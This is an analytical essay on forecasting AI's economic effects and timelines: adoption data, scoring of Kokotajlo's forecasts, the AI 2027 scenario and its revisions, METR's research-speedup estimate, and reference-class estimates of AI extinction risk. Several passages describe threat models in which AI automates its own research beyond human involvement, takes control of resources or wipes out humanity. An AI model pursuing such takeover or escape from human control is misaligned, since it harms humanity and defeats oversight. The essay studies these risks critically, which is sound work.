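By late 2026, many people had tried AI at work, but far fewer relied on it. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. About a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

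Software is a good test because AI is unusually capable at programming and programmers adopted it early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's account of their research, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A simple model shows how AI's abilities could grow faster than its effects. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work in a release, while planning, review and testing take the other 64%. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the total work falls to 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or about 77% of what it was. The same team can then produce 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56%, so a forecaster who relied on the trend in coding ability would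 greatly overestimate the growth in finished software.

The 36% was chosen to fit the results, not measured. Developers may also have put more into each release, or written code that they will release later. AI could also speed up the other 64%, which would raise the limit.

Effects on profit were also limited. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as before. That figure doesn't show how large the effects were, so profits could have grown at the companies that already benefited.

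Employment had not changed drastically either. HRD America reported that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a country with more than 150 million workers. It also estimated that construction work connected to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. Neither number measures AI's full effect. Companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the layoff count leaves out people whom firms would have hired if not for AI.

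These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but they are weak evidence against a sudden transformation later. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, predicted in 2021 that AI would not have accelerated economic growth by 2026. Both sides expected slow effects from current systems, and they expect different effects only if AI becomes much more capable.

### Testing one detailed forecast

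Kokotajlo made that prediction in *What 2026 looks like*, an essay he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He described the most plausible 2022 he could think of, then assumed it had happened and described 2023, and so on up to 2026. He wrote that he fully expected events to diverge from the story quickly.

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with him. The table compares his main forecasts with what happened.

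| Forecast | Year in the essay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology** | | |
| Companies turn language models into chatbots | 2022 | Right |
| The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 2024 | About right |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy at expert level | 2025 | Happened in 2022, with caveats |
| Running models for longer matters more than making them bigger | 2025 | Right |
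| AI assistants become useful, after training on games | 2026 | Right about assistants, wrong about games |
| **Economy** | | |
| Revenue covers training costs within about a year | 2023 | Right |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong; the shortage got worse |
| AI has not accelerated economic growth | 2026 | Roughly right |
| **Politics and culture** | | |
| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | Right, but began in 2022 |
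| AI propaganda surges | 2024–2026 | Much less than he expected |
| The internet splits into separate ideological territories | 2026 | Wrong |

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (December 2026) concluded that Kokotajlo's technical forecasts had held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly had not. Nardo lists the misses as AI propaganda, political persuasion by AI, censorship that sorts people into bubbles, and the split internet, in which Kokotajlo had imagined Mormons building a "Christian Coalition" network with its own email and payments. Kokotajlo also mentioned "Harris' election" in 2024 in passing, but Donald Trump won.

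Narayanan and Kapoor had reached almost the same verdict a year earlier, although they disagree with Kokotajlo about nearly everything else. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they called his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but wrote that his social ones were mostly wrong even about direction. They added that many widely predicted harms, such as AI manipulation of elections, had not happened, while few people had foreseen that flattering chatbots would feed some users' delusions. But they and Nardo were judging the same Kokotajlo essay, so their verdicts aren't independent evidence.

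In *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), an independent reader scored 35 of the essay's claims about 2022 to 2024. By the yearly counts, 19 were right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. The share fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. The evaluator had the impression that technical claims did better than social ones, but did not count the two groups separately.

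The scores are rough because the evaluator spent about an hour on them and relied mainly on intuition. The evaluator thought it was clearly wrong to predict that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 as the number of chatbot users grew more slowly, but a commenter thought that prediction was exactly right. The evaluator also praised the claim that companies would not train substantially bigger models in 2024, but Collier points out that they did train some.

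Nardo's contrast probably holds for this essay, but fewer independent failures support it than the list suggests. The forecasts about propaganda, persuasion, censorship and a divided internet were all parts of one story about AI and public opinion, so if that story was wrong at the start, the later misses followed from it. The social forecasts were also mostly for the later years, which are harder to predict, although the technical forecasts for those years did well. The economic forecasts don't fit the contrast neatly, because Kokotajlo was right about revenue and growth but wrong about chip factories.

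Kokotajlo's explanation for the failure suggests why politics is harder to extrapolate. In 2021 large technology companies seemed to be on the political left and were using moderation to influence debate. He assumed they would keep doing this with more powerful AI, and that conservatives would build their own networks in response. Instead, the companies moderated less, some of them backed Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter. Kokotajlo had extended a trend, as he did with computing power, but this one reversed within a few years.

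Social forecasts are also harder to score. Anyone can look up a benchmark result, but nobody outside the platforms and the groups running fake accounts knows how much AI propaganda there is or whether it changes minds. Kokotajlo told Collier that the effect could be as large as he had predicted without anyone realising it, or could be negligible. Forecasters can't correct their errors as easily when they don't find out how wrong they were.

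Nardo argues that this weakness now matters more, because the future of AI depends increasingly on politics. Examples include whether the US and China negotiate, how the public would respond to a serious accident, and whom voters would blame for lost jobs. We can't answer these questions by extrapolating AI's abilities, even if the trend is reliable. Political events could also change the trend itself, for example if a government restricted training or a conflict over Taiwan cut off the supply of chips.

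### When a forecast changes the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about society can affect what it predicts if enough people believe it. Sarma and colleagues list this effect, called reflexivity, among the limitations of current methods for forecasting AGI.

Some forecasts are partly self-fulfilling. Kokotajlo says that Shane Legg predicted in the 2000s that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, and that this led him to found DeepMind, now part of Google and one of the leading AI developers. Investors who expect powerful AI also pay for larger data centres, which help companies to build it. This makes high investment hard to interpret as evidence for a forecast. Sarma and colleagues treat it as a useful signal because investors are risking money on their judgement, but some may be investing because they believed earlier forecasts.

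Other forecasts turn out false partly because people act on them. If a warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks persuades companies to repair their software, fewer attacks succeed and the warning looks exaggerated. But a failed warning wasn't necessarily useful. Anyone who claims that it prevented a disaster needs to show that people took precautions because of it and that the precautions worked.

Beliefs about jobs can have similar effects. Narayanan points out that people who expect AI to replace them may try to get rich quickly instead of building skills. If AI instead makes skilled people more productive, those who didn't build skills will have missed the best time to learn. He also thinks that if AI researchers simply accept that machines will take over their work, the political backlash against AI will be stronger.

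Sometimes no published probability can be right, because people act on it. Suppose a government will regulate a dangerous use of AI only if forecasters put the chance of a disaster above 10%. The chance is 15% without regulation and 2% with it. If forecasters publish any number above 10%, the government regulates and the true chance is 2%. If they publish 10% or less, it doesn't regulate and the true chance is 15%.

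Forecasters can avoid the problem by publishing both probabilities with their conditions, 15% without regulation and 2% with it. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts because they help officials see what their decision would change. But only one of the conditions will come true, so nobody can directly score the other forecast.

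## What happened to AI 2027, the best-known fast scenario?

In April 2025, Kokotajlo published a second scenario, *AI 2027*, with the blogger Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. His first, a 2021 essay, was mostly right about the technology but mostly wrong about the politics. About 20 months of the second scenario's story can now be compared with events. The group has also published four revisions of its forecasts since December 2025, so readers can see why its views changed and by how much.

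### The story

Lifland told AXRP that many people warned of an AI takeover without working out how one would unfold from start to finish, and that the group wanted to do so. *Introducing AI 2027* summarises a scenario in which AI agents gradually improve through 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at programming in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The US government pulls the AI companies into a role like that of defence contractors, and China steals the leading American model. In one ending the race continues and AI wipes out humanity, and in the other the leading company slows down and people survive.

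AI 2027's authors have said that the scenario was close to the single most likely course for most of them, and faster than their median forecasts. But a scenario that gives each step its most likely length can be faster than the most likely total. Suppose there are two stages, and each has a 40% chance of taking one month, a 30% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking three. Picking the most likely length for each stage gives a total of two months, which has a 16% chance of being right. The most likely total is four months, at 33%.

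### How AI research could speed itself up

The plot depends on a feedback loop. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its AI agents to write the code for experiments, so its researchers can test more ideas. Some of these ideas are better training methods, which produce a more capable model from the same computing power. OpenBrain then uses that model for research, and the next round goes faster. At an early stage, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Later the AI writes all the code, and eventually it also chooses the experiments, so the speed of research no longer depends on people.

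Experiments need computing power as well as researchers, and researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. The loop therefore keeps accelerating progress only if each new model adds more to research than the next improvement requires.

These limits also mean that AI has to help researchers a great deal before overall progress speeds up much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress comes partly from better methods and partly from bigger training runs. If methods normally supply half of the progress, and training runs keep growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the required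 increase in labour at four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten after some months, because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

### The attack on the timeline model

The group published a forecasting model with the story, and in mid-2025 the blogger titotal wrote a long critique of the model. titotal mainly criticized its "superexponential" curve for the time horizon, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes 5.4, then 4.9, and infinitely many doublings take six months divided by 0.1, or five years. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after five years, however short it was at the start. If each doubling takes 5% less time, this happens after ten years.

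The 10% was therefore one of the most important numbers in the model. According to *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, titotal found that the forecasters had neither justified it nor allowed for any uncertainty about it. They did argue for the curve's general shape, on the grounds that people can work on projects of any length, so an AI that matches them must at some point stop having a limit. But this doesn't establish when the curve should start to bend, or how sharply.

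The AI 2027 team offered bounties for detailed criticism, updated the model and moved their median estimates about a year and a half later. They still gave a 25 to 40% chance that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead went further towards conceding titotal's point. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagree about how superexponential the trend should be, and that this can lead to "vastly different predictions".

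Gary Marcus made a weaker objection. He gave each of eight conditions for the scenario a 5% chance and multiplied them to get a probability of about four in a hundred billion. This assumes the conditions are independent, but several of them follow from faster AI research, so if one comes true the others become more likely. If each had a 70% chance given the ones before, the chance of all eight would be about 6%.

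### Four revisions in a year

The group replaced the model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo's own date moved less, from about 2027 to 2029, according to a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

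The milestones in these forecasts are easy to confuse. An Automated Coder (AC) exists when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The older "superhuman coder" milestone was similar but somewhat harder to reach. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

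| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Median | 10–90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Full coding automation | About 2027 | |
| 2025, with the first model | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | Late 2029 | |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Mid-2028 | |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | November 2027 | January 2027 – April 2030 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | AC | January 2029 | January 2027 – January 2050 |
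| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | January 2030 | June 2027 – October 2070 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | End of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | All authors | SAR | During 2027 | |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April change in Kokotajlo's date. Lifland's date moved by a similar amount. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four because new models had done well and METR had revised its tasks. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder (AC) would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling time, that second revision alone moves his date about six months earlier, which is more than a third of the whole change.

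In August the authors added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months and the level needed for an AC at 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

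Nobody knows the current uplift. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 delays Kokotajlo's date by a year, to May 2029. Starting from 4, and using the doubling time of about 3.5 months that the staff surveys suggest, brings it forward to about May 2027.

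All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found "somewhat encouraging". The agreement is only slightly encouraging, since the same people chose the inputs to all three.

### How closely events followed the story

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) also compares the pace of real events with the pace in *AI 2027*. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace on the things they could count. They later raised this to 75%, which means that a change that took nine months in the story took 12 in reality. By August their estimate was 70 to 90%.

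That is an impressive result for a story that many readers took as science fiction. But the average mixes very different things, including benchmark scores, data centres and revenue, while the story depends most on how much AI speeds up AI research. In the February grading, that speedup was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted for that date.

Revenue, however, was higher than AI 2027 predicted. Todd notes that the scenario's largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

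AI 2027 made its clearest political error about China, predicting that by mid-2026 the Chinese Communist Party would have merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a national priority. The authors accepted in August that this had apparently not happened. They were closer on the technical gap, which they put at six months and later estimated at about four. Their largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had hardly changed on the survey measure they had chosen.

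### The November 2026 update

On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and within a week the AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates again. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

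METR's main measure combined the results of many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, and since October 2025 they had gained about 29 a year. METR estimated that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

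METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Both inputs matter:

| Increase in pace | If AI causes 50% of the extra | If AI causes 80% of the extra |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 times | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 times | 1.9 | 2.4 |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adopted the figure of 1.7 for how much AI speeds up progress. In the *AI 2027* story, AI doesn't reach that speed-up until about April 2027, so on this measure the world had gone from well behind the story to five months ahead of it. In the group's model forecasts from August, less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was below 4% even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the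 three.

All the authors now expected an SAR in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. They called this second milestone Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. Several methods supported the SAR date, though they disagreed by more than a year:

| Method | Predicted date of an SAR |
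|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift for each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from the least trustworthy method. The authors ran the August model many times with different inputs, kept only the runs that reached a speed-up of 1.7 in November, and took their median. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one run in 25 qualified. If the August model was wrong about how AI speeds up research, those runs may match METR's figure for the wrong reasons. The date moved later when the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May. They looked for the mistake in the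 model but reached no strong conclusion.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic told METR that it redacted the assessment to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers move faster. The curve behind the 1.9 is public. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but its detailed reasons and its estimates of algorithmic progress are missing. 凤凰网 notes that much less public evidence supports the 80%, and so the 1.7, than supports the 1.9.

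METR's reading still deserves some trust, because METR takes no payment for such work, was free to say which conclusions rested on redacted material, and disagreed with Anthropic in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had made its research much faster, though less than twice as fast. In a private version of that report, the company's central estimate was just under twice as fast, and METR calculated 1.97 times from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought that they might already have passed the company's early warning threshold.

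But METR, which had access to the redacted evidence, wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it.

### What critics answered

The most detailed reply came from Tadepalli (2026), who had initially endorsed METR's findings. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* argues that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more of this computing power when they become more productive. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, if it had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

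Tadepalli also distrusts what staff say about their own productivity. In informal polls at Anthropic, reported uplift reached 12 times in October. He calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI gave its own researchers a similar choice, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3 times, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%, though he thinks the real effect is somewhat larger.

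The OpenAI survey compares new AI with older AI, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. It also concerns a different company. Even so, it is better evidence than asking people to estimate a multiple, because its respondents have to say what they would give up.

Tadepalli's two figures, 1.24 from experiments and about 1.11 from AI's help, multiply to slightly less than 1.4. That matches METR's result when it included other companies' models, but is well below the higher estimate of 1.9. His explanation therefore accounts for nearly all of the acceleration if the lower estimate is right, but less than half if the higher one is.

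His other main objection is that the step from an SAR to a TED-AI may need data from medicine, law or management that AI research can't supply. This objection doesn't depend on the size of the speed-up, and METR's findings don't weaken it because METR studied only AI research. The group's forecast for a TED-AI is therefore weaker than its forecast for an SAR.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the authors had moved in the right direction but too far. He put the probability of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought many people were overreacting to one report and should have changed their minds months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying.

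### Sound updating or a fragile model?

A forecaster who changes dates as the evidence changes can still be reliable, and is better than one who never does. Readers should worry if they can predict the next change, because the forecaster is then leaving out something already known. In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his date for coding automation later. He then moved it earlier three times, and he published a reason for every change. Three moves in the same direction are weak evidence that each was too small, but his November view is also well within the range he gave in August.

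Lifland's change is harder to explain as a routine update. In August his median for an AC was January 2030, with only a 10% chance by June 2027. In November he thought that an SAR, which is harder to achieve, would probably arrive in 2027. Suppose his probability of that rose from 15% to 55%. His new evidence would then have to be about seven times as likely if an SAR arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't. A benchmark trend that could have sped up by 1.1 to 2.9 times isn't that strong on its own. The authors had other evidence too, but they called METR's report the biggest single influence, and much of its force comes from trusting METR's judgement of material the authors hadn't seen.

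The model itself does look fragile. The December version gave later dates largely because it assumed that AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding. In November METR's estimate contradicted the model on almost exactly that point. Changes to this assumption have therefore helped to move the forecast by years in one direction and then back, and researchers still can't measure the speedup well. Estimates from METR's controlled study, Anthropic's polls and OpenAI's survey range from 1.04 to 12, though they covered different people, models and kinds of work.

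It may also be hard to tell whether the new forecast has come true. Whether an SAR exists depends on which researchers a company would rather lose, and no company is likely to test that. Outsiders may have to rely on another assessment like METR's, based on whatever evidence the company shares.

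## Which past cases should AI be compared with?

A forecaster who distrusts detailed models like the one behind *AI 2027* can look at what happened in similar cases instead. But people disagree about which cases are similar to AI, and each choice gives a different base rate.

This is called the reference class problem, and it affects ordinary forecasts too. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the classes of 60-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, which all have different death rates. An insurer can look for enough people who are all three to estimate a death rate, but forecasters can't do the same for AI, because no past technology spread across most industries, helped to design its successors and seemed as if it might become more capable than its makers. Forecasters who compare AI with past cases hope to avoid relying on a theory of how it will affect the world, but they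 need such a theory to decide which of these features matters most.

### Inventions

One class is general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and computers, which spread to most industries. Their histories give some idea of how quickly AI might spread, which would be over decades if it followed electricity. But they can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to transform the economy, because people add a technology to this list only after it has done so.

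Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, reduced this problem by starting from a general list of historic inventions and estimating how often one changes the world about as much as writing or the Industrial Revolution did. He got a 1.3% chance within 50 years when he counted every invention on the list, and 18% when he counted only the kinds that might have looked transformative in advance. The estimate is therefore about fourteen times higher if AI belongs in the second group. He also had to judge which inventions had looked promising when he already knew how they had turned out.

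He used the list again to estimate the chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction. None has, but a short run of harmless inventions doesn't prove that the risk is zero. He therefore used a standard correction, which adds half an extinction and half a non-extinction to the record. After *n* harmless inventions, the estimated risk from the next one is:

0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

His estimate is 5% if he counts nine categories of threatening invention, and 0.6% if he counts 81 separate inventions. Both figures depend heavily on the half an extinction he added to the count. Nine harmless cases also rule out very little, since humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving all nine if each category had carried a 40% risk of extinction.

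### Failed prophecies and the problem of survival

Sceptics often compare warnings about AI with earlier predictions of doom. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues predicted in *Science* that the world would end on Friday 13 November 2026. Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that they fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past population. On this curve, growth accelerates until the population becomes infinite, and each doubling takes roughly half the time remaining until then. A doubling that started in 1960 would take about 30 years, but one that started at the end of 2025 would take only six months.

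The choice of 13 November was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the paper's fine print gave a margin of five and a half years either way. But the formula matched the real population until the 1990s, so it would have passed every check for about 30 years.

This case is a good argument against extending an accelerating curve until it reaches infinity. It applies to the superexponential curve in the *AI 2027* group's first model, which also became infinite on a fixed date. It is a weaker argument against warnings about AI that don't rely on such a curve.

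Failed predictions of utopia belong in this class too, and so does Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would do all human work by 1985. But there is no agreed list of such predictions, so the class has no real base rate. If people had made 100 clear predictions of human extinction and all had failed, Freitas-Groff's formula would give the next one a 0.5% chance. Such a list would also be biased, because people tend to remember a warning as a prophecy of doom only if it was wrong, and to remember a correct warning, such as one about a pandemic, as a good forecast.

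Predictions of extinction have a further problem because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. If 1,000 planets each invented ten dangerous technologies, and each technology had a 20% chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 107 planets would survive all ten. Historians on every surviving planet would find ten technologies and no extinctions, so the formula would give them a 4.5% risk from the next technology, when the true risk is 20%. If the true risk were 1%, about 904 planets would survive, and their historians would find the same record.

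Survivors therefore can't infer the risk of extinction directly from their own history. Their survival might still be some evidence that the risk was low, since more planets survive when the risk is low, but philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound.

Forecasters can partly avoid survivorship bias by counting events that leave witnesses. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts disasters that killed a large share of humanity and extinctions of other species. Freitas-Groff also argues that survival distorts the record mainly for old natural risks, such as asteroids, because newer risks, such as nuclear weapons and synthetic biology, have had little time to eliminate potential observers. This is reasonable if the newer risks were small, but their size is part of what forecasters are trying to estimate.

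### Sudden jumps in technology

Some AI scenarios involve a sudden jump in ability, so another approach is to ask how often technologies have jumped before. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measured each jump by how many years of ordinary progress it skipped. If a measure has been rising by two units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

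A study last substantially updated in 2020 examined 38 trends. In 12 of them (32%), progress clearly jumped ahead of the earlier trend by a century or more at least once, and just ten events caused all of these jumps. Nuclear weapons, for instance, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

That 32% is too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain a jump. They had collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have made one, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The figure also covers the whole period of the data, which for some trends was centuries. These large, clear jumps happened at an average rate of 0.001 per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per decade.

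Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the expected trend. The tonnage of the British navy's largest warships made 11 jumps of at least ten years' progress when compared with steady exponential growth, but none when compared with a curve that allowed for acceleration.

Thirteen of the 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, had a jump of at least ten years' progress, compared with two of the six trends in how well a product did its job. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion, and penicillin caused no jump in the trend of US deaths from syphilis. This is some reason to expect jumps in AI's benchmark scores more often than in its effects on the economy or health. But the researchers may have chosen some features because they had already heard about the jump.

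The low rate of jumps is evidence against an overnight leap in AI's abilities, but not against very fast progress. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in a year without a jump.

### Shifts in economic growth

In the fastest scenarios, AI makes the whole economy grow many times faster. Growth has sped up that much before, though only over very long periods. The economist Robin Hanson modelled the value of everything people have produced since two million BC as a series of periods, each with steady exponential growth (Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*). In his preferred model, the transition from one period to the next can be sharp or gradual.

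| Period | Time for world output to double | Speed-up over the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

The model predicts that world output will eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. When Hanson wrote, world output was doubling about every 15 years. If the next shift multiplied the industrial pace by as much as the earlier shifts did, output would double every one to two and a half weeks.

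Hanson's simpler model, which adds together four exponential curves, fits the past almost as well as his preferred model, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It puts the next doubling time anywhere from less than three weeks to four years. When he tested both models using only data up to 1900, the simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold. The two models' dates for the next shift range from 1963 to 2162, and three had already passed when he revised the paper in 2000.

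Two past shifts, or three if the growth of animal brains counts as an earlier period, are too few to show how large such shifts usually are or how often they happen. The data are also poor, because estimates of prehistoric output are mostly guesses about population. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built an elaborate model of long-run growth doubted that "fancy math" gave more insight than verbal debate.

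Even so, as Open Philanthropy argued, 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out a speed-up, given how much growth has accelerated over the whole of history. One objection is that no part of the economy yet shows explosive growth. In Hanson's model, a new kind of growth appears in a small part of the economy before it affects the total, so this objection would weaken if a sector began to grow explosively.

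### More capable species and societies

Many warnings about AI compare it to the arrival of humans. Nick Bostrom pointed out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, and argued that humanity's fate could come to depend on machines in the same way.

Freitas-Groff tried to quantify this comparison. Roughly half of the species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out soon after humans arrived, but as far as he knows, no other great ape has driven any species to extinction. The average is about 6% across all eight living species of great ape, and 0.1% across all 450 species of primate. These averages treat humans as one case among many, so someone who thinks AI will be more like humans than like lemurs has reason to choose an estimate closer to half.

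Humans also seem to have done more damage where they arrived suddenly. In the Americas and Australia, 62 to 80% of megafauna died out, compared with 11 to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff sees this as a possible parallel to a fast arrival of superhuman AI.

An important weakness of the comparison is that people design AI and can try to give it goals they approve of, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans wanted. The causes of extinction could also be very different, since the hunting and disease that killed many animals may have no close equivalent for AI.

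Freitas-Groff gives no extinction rate for encounters between human societies, though these might seem a closer match. He considered using the decline of indigenous peoples, including a projection that 90% of minority languages will disappear. He rejected this because much of the decline came from people joining or being absorbed into other societies.

Freitas-Groff treated governments and companies as agents more capable than any one person, and estimated that they control between 5% and 50% of various resources, with an average of 20%. This reference class is hard to interpret because people own, staff and vote for these organisations, but it does suggest that a more capable agent can take control of a large share of resources without killing anyone. Across all his classes, he estimated that superhuman AGI would control 5 to 60% of humanity's current resources, far above his estimates for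 extinction.

### Combining the classes

Freitas-Groff concluded that the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2070 could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines his classes. He shows how he calculated averages, but not how he calculated the two ends of that range.

He first averaged the estimates within each class, giving less weight to those that largely repeated one another, and then averaged across classes. He gave the most weight to newly capable species, followed by other known threats of extinction, and much less to the rest. He chose these weights by judgement. The table shows his averages for the risk of extinction over 50 years.

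| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Incidents with existing AI | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| **Combined** | **3.75%** | **0.032%** |

The largest estimates dominate the arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average. The geometric mean, which Freitas-Groff applied to odds, gives more influence to very small estimates. For example, if one class gives a risk of 10% and another gives 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is about 0.1%. Some of his estimates were zero, which would have made the geometric mean zero, so he replaced them with the next lowest value.

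His two combined results differ by a factor of more than 100, even though they use the same classes. Both results cover the first 50 years after superhuman AGI arrives, so they apply to 2070 only if AGI arrives very soon. If it arrived in 2050, only 20 of those years would fall before 2070.

Freitas-Groff calls the work "rough" and presents the results as a starting point. He thinks they show that the risk deserves attention, but that most classes of past cases don't support a probability of extinction above 50%. Only his direct comparison between humans and megafauna gives a much higher figure.

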